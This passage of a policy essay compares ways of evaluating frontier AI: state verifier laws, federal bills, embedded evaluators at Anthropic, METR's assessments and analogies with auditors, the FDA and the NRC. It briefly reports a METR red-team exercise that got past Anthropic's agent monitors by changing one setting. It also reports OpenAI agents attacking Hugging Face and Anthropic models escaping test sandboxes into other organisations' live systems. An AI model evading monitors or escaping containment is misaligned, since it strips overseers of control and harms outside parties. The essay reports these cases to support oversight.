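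California's grounds for revoking a verifier's designation are also narrower than the federal draft's. The agency must consider breaches of standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. The list does not include obsolete methods or verified models that later prove dangerous. The agency could treat either as evidence of incompetence but is not required to.

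Registration under AB 1405 is easier to get than designation. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that explains the basis for its claims of accuracy, but does not have to pass an examination. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the law's independence and competence requirements, so large accounting firms will find it easy to enter the market.

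The federal proposals have also changed. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act to leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

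*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each advanced model's release and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on IVOs for evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would use government evaluators instead. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers might have to decide for themselves much of what counts as safe.

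### A fuller division of labour

Kalkar and colleagues think a licence and an audit are not enough, because verifiers need other institutions to set the rules, settle disputes and check their work. They want to give these jobs to separate bodies so that no organisation makes a rule, applies it and judges its own performance.

One proposal gives the example of a tutoring program for schools, built on a frontier model. Legislators would decide which uses of AI were risky enough to need a verifier, and a standards body would write the minimum requirements for the evaluation. A designation body would approve verifiers for particular kinds of work, and some would already be approved for education. Another body would certify individual evaluators. The tutoring company would pay into a pooled fund, and the fund's administrator would assign the verifier.

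Before testing, the verifier would write down its question, the exact version of the program, its methods and the evidence it needed. If the company refused to hand something over, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority could make a binding decision. The verifier could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. That option is sensible because a company might otherwise pass by withholding the records that would have made it fail.

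After the evaluation, the company could correct faults or dispute the findings. The verifier would test the corrections, and a panel of other approved verifiers would hear technical disputes. The company, the designation body, and any regulator or court that had to act on the report would get it in full. The public would get a statement of the result and its limits. The result would apply only to the version and use that the verifier examined, so a school could not rely on it for a different program built on the same model.

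The designation body would then review some of the verifier's evaluations, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. It could accept an evaluation, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. After serious or repeated failures, the verifier would receive no new assignments and could lose its designation.

Most of these bodies do not exist, and each would need money and experts. The procedure might also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release models about two months apart. If a verifier had to go to arbitration over access and then to a panel over its findings, the developer might replace the model before anyone published a result.

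They also complain that the current laws and bills serve frontier developers and focus on catastrophic risk. An employer may use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the second use is likely to need a verifier. Testing the model in a laboratory would not show whether the employer was rejecting people unfairly. Companies that buy AI also have trouble checking it themselves. Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system, could not give the state's auditors complete and timely records.

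This criticism applies to the federal bills and to Illinois, which focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It applies less to Connecticut, whose pilot covers AI systems and uses risk standards set by the state, and to California, whose criteria cover any AI "system or model in operation". There is a reasonable case for starting with frontier developers, because employment and consumer agencies already police some everyday harms, while few bodies can examine an unreleased model. But if only frontier developers offer well-paid work, verifiers will hire and train people for that work, and schools and hospitals may find that nobody can help them.

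### Competing to be lenient

If a company can choose its verifier, it may choose the one most likely to approve its model. A strict verifier would lose business, and the others would learn not to be strict. Verifiers would then compete by offering cheaper and more lenient audits instead of better methods.

Credit rating agencies are the usual warning about state-approved private verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the government had designated these agencies. This approval did not stop them from giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and it may have made investors trust the ratings more.

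Lawsuits, a bad reputation and the loss of its licence might restrain a lenient verifier. The June draft would weaken the first two. It would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take on this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection would also cover careless firms. The draft would also exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might never discover which verifiers did poor work. Each developer would hire its own verifier from the licensed list. Restraining lenient verifiers would therefore depend almost entirely on CAISI's willingness to revoke licences.

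A government's threat to close a verifier is weaker if there are only a few of them. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were large enough to audit most of America's biggest companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it. A government that had licensed three verifiers for frontier AI might be just as reluctant to close one.

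### What inspection did for financial audits

The best evidence that a public body can improve private auditors comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Before then, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Now PCAOB inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

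One effect was to drive out weak firms. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 law. These firms were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided inspection or broken the PCAOB's rules. After their clients moved to new auditors, the clients became more likely to receive a warning that they might go out of business, which suggests that the new auditors were stricter. However, the law changed many other things at the same time, so inspection may not be the only cause.

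*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, a 2016 paper by Phillip Lamoreaux, offers a better comparison. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors at home, and some governments had refused to let American inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection warned about failing businesses and reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls more often than auditors who were not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits, but all these companies had to follow American rules for listed companies.

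*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, draws on differences in when inspection reached auditors and companies. Share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under the new regime, apparently because investors found the accounts more believable. Investors' trust can be mistaken, but together with the other two studies, this result makes a good case that inspection improved audits.

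Two decades of inspection by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have not made auditors reliable. Its inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These figures overstate the problem across the profession because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, but they still show that serious faults are common.

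The published inspection reports also did little to help companies choose a good auditor. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman compared them with the older peer reviews and found that clients did not seem to treat the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of quality. One likely reason is that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. An AI agency that wanted verifiers to compete on quality would have to publish more.

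### An agency without experts

An agency with no technical staff could still check whether a verifier owned shares in its client, kept proper records or had lied on its application. Much of California's list consists of such things, which a competent lawyer or accountant could investigate.

The agency could not judge whether the verifier's tests were any good. Irregular and AISI got different results for GPT-6 Astra, and the documents might be in perfect order in both cases. An official comparing the results would need to know how each test network worked and which was more like a real company's defences.

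PCAOB inspectors also have advantages that an AI agency would lack. They can check an auditor's work against detailed accounting rules, and companies sometimes have to correct their accounts later, which exposes mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues find that AI evaluation still has no established process for showing that a method measures what it is supposed to. The agency's inspectors would often have to judge the method as well as how the verifier used it.

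This kind of oversight is expensive. The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million, though it oversees the auditors of thousands of companies and an AI agency would start with a handful. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405, which covered only enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). By comparison, Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for all its work in fiscal 2026.

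Outside experts could fill part of the gap. California must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the federal draft provides for expert panels. These experts can help write criteria, but there are so few qualified evaluators that it would be harder to find enough people without conflicts of interest to inspect verifiers' work every year.

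A government institute could supply permanent inspectors. The June draft would give the licensing job to one, CAISI, and let the Commerce Department pay its technical experts up to the Vice President's salary. Kalkar and colleagues object to a designation body that also conducts evaluations, because it would have a conflict of interest. For instance, if CAISI had found a model safe, it might be too quick to fault a verifier that found the opposite. Separate teams for testing and inspection would reduce this risk but would split a small staff.

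The agency could also pay a second verifier to repeat a sample of the first one's evaluations. This would catch some careless work without requiring a large staff of inspectors, but when the two verifiers disagreed, someone at the agency would still have to work out which was right.

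## Evaluators whom developers invite or hire

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and California has until then to write its criteria for approving verifiers. Developers can give evaluators access now, and some already have. Supporters of evaluation by agreement think a willing company will show outsiders more, and sooner, than a law could force it to.

### What an evaluator can see from inside

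In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the fullest case yet for putting evaluators inside developers. Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface, so they can learn what the model can do but not whether the company would notice an agent misbehaving on its own network. Detection depends on monitoring software, permissions and working habits that outsiders do not see. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote testing, but the real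 ones change all the time, and the evaluator would struggle to confirm that the copy still matched.

Such failures have already happened. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Charnock and colleagues list three cases in which Anthropic's models got out of badly configured cyber tests and into other organisations' live systems, and a similar case at Meta.

Evaluators on the premises can also ask follow-up questions. During the investigation at OpenAI, they asked how the company had compiled the data they were reading and requested a fuller set of transcripts. If evaluators are already on the premises when something goes wrong, an investigation can start sooner because they know the systems and have signed the contracts.

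Security is another argument for having evaluators work on site. To give them remote access, a company has to send credentials over the internet, where someone may steal them. If the evaluators come to its office, the company can give them its own laptops, log what they do and check what they take away, so it may be willing to show them more.

Developers have selfish reasons to agree to outside evaluation. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident had temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". An evaluator who found the weakness beforehand would have cost much less.

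Working inside a developer may also be the best way for evaluators to keep their technical knowledge current. They can observe a model during training, while outsiders have to infer what the company did from the finished product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine the unpublished evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

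The evidence for all this comes from a few small exercises. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. The March exercise at Anthropic is better evidence, because it found real faults that a remote tester would probably have missed. But Anthropic had good reason to want those faults found, and a finding that a company should delay a profitable model would be a harder test.

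### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access, though Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

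Anthropic began with METR. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture is more commercial. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year each, far more than AISI's £66 million.

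Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that it wants its evaluators to hold no shares in Anthropic and not to depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole could survive losing one client, but the people at Faculty whose jobs depend on the contract might fear losing it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and alarming findings could discourage those businesses.

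The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends outside evaluation to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord set no dates, so officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines. Each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

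The arrangements differ mainly in who pays and in how much the evaluator may say.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | What access? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | The company, unless its evaluator takes no fee | No minimum among the December commitments | No rule among the December commitments |
| METR at Anthropic, since October 2026 | Anthropic, if METR agrees | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR, but Anthropic can redact sensitive material |
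| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No reporting standard yet |
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, if METR agreed | METR's donors, with free tokens from OpenAI | A model without guardrails and its chain of thought in June; later, six days on the premises | METR, though OpenAI could block some conclusions of the June evaluation |

OpenAI's earlier work with METR is the best guide to how the company might carry out Altman's promise. In all four arrangements, the developer chooses its evaluator.

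### Non-profits that decline developers' money

METR does not charge for its assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. Later donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it could not remove.

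METR uses the tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so if a company stopped supplying them, it would disrupt METR's other work as well as its work on that company's models. METR could buy tokens with donations, but would then have less to spend on staff.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

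AVERI has taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they were not executives. METR would refuse a gift from a current employee. Brundage defends the donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Employees may well want that, but many are also paid partly in shares, so a damaging finding could cost them money.

AVERI does not conduct audits, so this matters less for it than it would for METR, and it has less need of free access to models. Its more relevant conflict of interest may involve the audit industry. Its funders include Fathom, which campaigns for private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them. Both would gain if audits became common, so they might prefer too much auditing to too little.

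### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough invited assessment so far examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models can do much of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Developers hold most of the evidence on how much this is happening.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

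The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depended on METR's method, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

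METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI's share matters because acceleration caused by more staff or chips would be less likely to lead to further acceleration.

METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

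Anthropic allowed METR to publish this criticism but had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

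Anthropic's explanation is plausible. A competitor could use details of how the company trains its models to move faster, which might make the public less safe. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

The redactions also prevented other experts from checking METR's reading of the evidence. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. With access to it, other experts might have argued for a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Because they have to rely on METR's judgement, METR's refusal of developers' money matters more here than it would in a report that anyone could check.

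### Vetoes and redactions

METR's rights to publish improved during 2026. When METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. The newer arrangement for embedded evaluators removes the veto but still lets Anthropic redact passages, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

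Yet the review written under a veto was published in full, while redactions removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. The most likely reason is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had extensive private data. If deeper access usually leads to heavier redaction, embedded evaluators will know much more than they can publish.

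A veto can affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who fears a veto may leave out a criticism before the company sees the draft. Such self-censorship can't be measured directly, but METR has published some blunt criticism. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey about the use of models had too small a sample and badly framed questions, and so provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating all of it.

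Charnock and colleagues recommend terms that would make it harder to suppress a finding. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep control of the text. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction was important to the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious concerns that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

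Another of their suggestions could undo much of this. To reassure nervous developers, they mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. A company could pull out whenever the result looked bad, and the public would see mostly favourable reports. Evaluators should at least be free to announce that a company has withdrawn.

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, which would partly make up for heavy redaction. If AISI or CAISI had read the full November assessment, they could have told the public whether they agreed with METR, without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

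### Evaluation on the developer's terms

Under the Accord, companies choose their own evaluators. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) imagines a developer that hires a firm to test its safety controls, agrees a narrow scope and receives a favourable report. Customers might take the report as a general endorsement, even if the firm had left out the main risks or helped to design the controls. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

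The December deadlines make this problem worse. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have committed to hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, but minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January. A company will therefore choose its auditor before it has settled what the auditor should check, and it may be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards. The commitments set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and the companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

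Anthropic already has METR and Accenture, so it could probably meet the December deadline without doing anything new. Companies starting from nothing will find few experienced evaluators to hire. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. If the six people it has placed at Anthropic are all among them, more than a fifth of those staff are working at one company. Placing six people at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36. Charnock and colleagues accept that the work will strain evaluators more than developers, though they expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment could help, but only if the new evaluators are free to work for other companies or for governments.

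The blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks more staff would not solve the basic problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* concludes that METR is not, partly because of social ties between the two organisations but mainly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing, and a bank cannot remove them for writing a bad report. The Accord is no stronger in this respect because it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

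Anthropic argues that its evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable", and does not present them as a substitute for its own responsibility. It also concedes that nobody has yet set standards for their access or their reports. This is a fair defence of the arrangement as a first step. Expelling METR after a critical report would also embarrass a company that had advertised METR's presence, although that might do it less harm than delaying an important model.

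Other parties could put pressure on developers that refuse audits. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might demand audits before covering a developer, and large customers before buying its models. Investors might also demand them, and a publicly traded developer could face lawsuits if it had skipped audits and its share price fell after an accident. These pressures would encourage good audits, rather than just any audit, only if insurers and investors could tell the difference.

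Voluntary evaluation can also put companies that cooperate at a legal disadvantage. A court may order a developer to hand over what an embedded evaluator wrote, as a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that never let evaluators in would have no such report. Charnock and colleagues warn that this risk could discourage companies from taking part or lead them to offer less access.

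A law could remove that advantage by making every large developer accept an evaluator. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and the Illinois audits will be compulsory. But those audits will check only whether the developer has complied with the state's law, and the developer will still choose the auditor.

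## Regulators with legal powers and their own evaluators

If a government regulator had legal powers and employed its own evaluators, a developer could not choose or refuse its evaluator. The regulator could demand records, test an unreleased model and block its release. It would combine the scientific staff of an institute like AISI with the kind of authority that governments already have over medicines and nuclear plants.

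### The case for power

Supporters of this approach argue that decision-makers can easily ignore an expert who has no power over them. Their best example is CAISI, whose tests had little influence on the export controls for Anthropic's models. AISI has had more influence, but the developers who acted on its findings wanted to fix the faults, so its record doesn't show whether a developer would hold back a profitable model on its advice.

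Supporters also expect legal powers to help regulators recruit experts, because scientists have more reason to accept a government salary if their judgement can stop a product. This is plausible, but AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff without that power.

Several groups want Congress to act. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory, independent audits, but did not ask for government employees to do them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* goes further and calls CAISI "an obvious choice" to decide whether a model is safe to release. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have given the testing to the Department of Energy.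 It would have required any developer above a computing threshold to submit its models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The US government already acts, in effect, as a gatekeeper for American developers, although Congress never created that role. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The government's review framework is officially voluntary. In August five Democratic senators complained that this oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A law could at least specify what evidence a developer must supply, who decides and how to appeal.

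### How the FDA gained its authority

*Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the fullest account of how a regulator acquires this kind of power.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had just joined the FDA. She found the safety data inadequate and declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell resubmitted it and complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for better evidence for more than a year. Then doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. After the Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and required companies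 to prove that their drugs worked.

Carpenter attributes this to FDA scientists, who had spent two decades raising the standard of evidence, sometimes beyond what the law clearly required. Companies complied because the FDA could hold up their next drug. Kelsey's refusal showed the public what those scientists did, and the agency's reputation then helped it gain more power. In 1963 the FDA set out the phases of clinical trials, which shaped companies' research years before they applied for approval.

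An AI regulator with a veto might have a similar effect. If developers knew that the regulator would ask how they monitored their agents, they would have a reason to build better monitoring during training. However, the FDA had more than 20 years to earn the deference it enjoyed after 1962, whereas a new AI regulator would start with a veto but no record of using it well.

Thalidomide also exposed a gap in the law, which let companies distribute drugs before they were approved. While Kelsey was refusing approval, Merrell gave American doctors about 2.5 million tablets for what it called research, and some American babies suffered the same birth defects. AI developers also use models before releasing them. OpenAI was running the agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so a check at release would have come too late.

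### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

Carpenter doubts that governments can simply copy the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell discuss approval regulation, in which a company must carry out a minimum set of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. The comparison with drugs is partly reasonable, because customers cannot judge the safety of either product for themselves. A company that needs approval also has to produce evidence it might otherwise avoid collecting.

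Carpenter and Ezell find four areas where the comparison is weak. One is defining the product. A drug is a particular chemical at a particular dose for a particular disease, but a developer can retrain an AI model after approval, and a customer can connect it to new tools that let it do things nobody tested.

The possible harms of AI are also harder to estimate than those of drugs. Drug reviewers can compare heart attack rates in two groups of patients, but nobody can run a trial that exposes half the world's power grids to a hostile AI agent, and evaluators may not know which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning that people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.

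Their other two concerns are that AI risks may spread beyond users and that many organisations share responsibility for a model. A model that helps someone make a virus could hurt people who have never used AI, whereas a dangerous drug mainly hurts the people who take it. One company may train the model, another may run it and a third may build the product that causes the harm, so a licence for the first company would not control the other two.

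They recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. This suggests giving a regulator the power to inspect models before the power to license them, though a government may still want an emergency power to stop a model in the meantime.

The FDA also differs from the regulator that AI campaigners usually have in mind because it seldom tests drugs itself. Companies run the trials, and FDA staff scrutinise the results. An AI regulator could do the same for routine tests, but it would have more reason to run its own tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer that finds none can release its model sooner.

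### Who does the checking in other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Each case is a typical product or security system from a sector that governments class as critical infrastructure and that has especially rapid innovation. Eight are from the United States: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, electricity grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

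They scored each industry on how severe and uncertain its risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims and how sensitive the necessary information was. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with high scores, and in those dominated by a few companies. They did a lot of it in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. They did less for radio devices and company accounts, because there were too many for officials to check and a mistake usually did less harm.

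Frontier AI has few developers, its risks are uncertain, and some tests require secret information about weapons. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do most governance and security audits and run standard tests that need no special access.

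The comparison shows what governments have chosen to do, which may not be what works best. Stein and colleagues assumed that a system is likely to be effective if it suits its industry, and did not measure whether public auditors found more faults. Some of their measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to represent public concern. Aviation auditing is also less public than its position in the comparison suggests, because the American regulator delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees.

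Stein and colleagues estimated staffing needs by scaling other regulators' workforces to an American AI industry then worth $25 billion. Their estimate suggests that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of people working on AI audits, with up to a dozen collecting evidence about a single threat. Many would have to be scientists or engineers, who make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams. Stein and colleagues call this a rough first estimate, and the industry has grown since. Even so, it implies that AISI, probably the strongest government institute, would be small for a regulator.

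They also found that public bodies in healthcare, aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped the public bodies write standard guidelines, and over time private auditors could take on work that officials had done. The American bills that rely on private verifiers would skip most of the period in which officials learn by doing the work themselves.

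### Government inspectors on the premises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. It normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each operating site. They live nearby and spend their working days at the plant, where they watch the control room, check repairs and read maintenance records. When they need a specialist, they can call on the NRC's regional office.

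Federal rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The rules also forbid the owner's staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one site, because someone who works beside the same managers for too long may come to trust them too much.

Resident inspectors do not catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had inspectors at the plant while the damage was growing, and staff at its headquarters had suspected that reactors of this type might have cracks. The agency had the power to close the plant but was reluctant to use it, and let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection. The NRC's inspector general later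 found that officials had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner.

The SAFE AI Act would bring a similar system to AI. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Unlike METR's access at Anthropic, these evaluators' access would not depend on the company's goodwill.

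The NRC's rotation rule would be hard to copy. A reactor changes slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful for years. An AI company may rebuild its monitoring systems several times in that time, and a new evaluator would need time to understand each version. Moving evaluators every year or two would make them less attached to a company but would waste some of what they had learned. It would also send someone who knew Anthropic's training methods to work inside OpenAI. AI developers have more secrets that a rival could use than electricity companies do, so they would probably demand strict limits on where an evaluator could go next.

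The SAFE draft would also require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the law would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

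One part of the draft would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models improved, or how much computing and other resources went into them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Resources would be easier to regulate than the rate of improvement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so a developer accused of improving its models too quickly could argue for whichever method gave the lowest figure.

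### Approval before release

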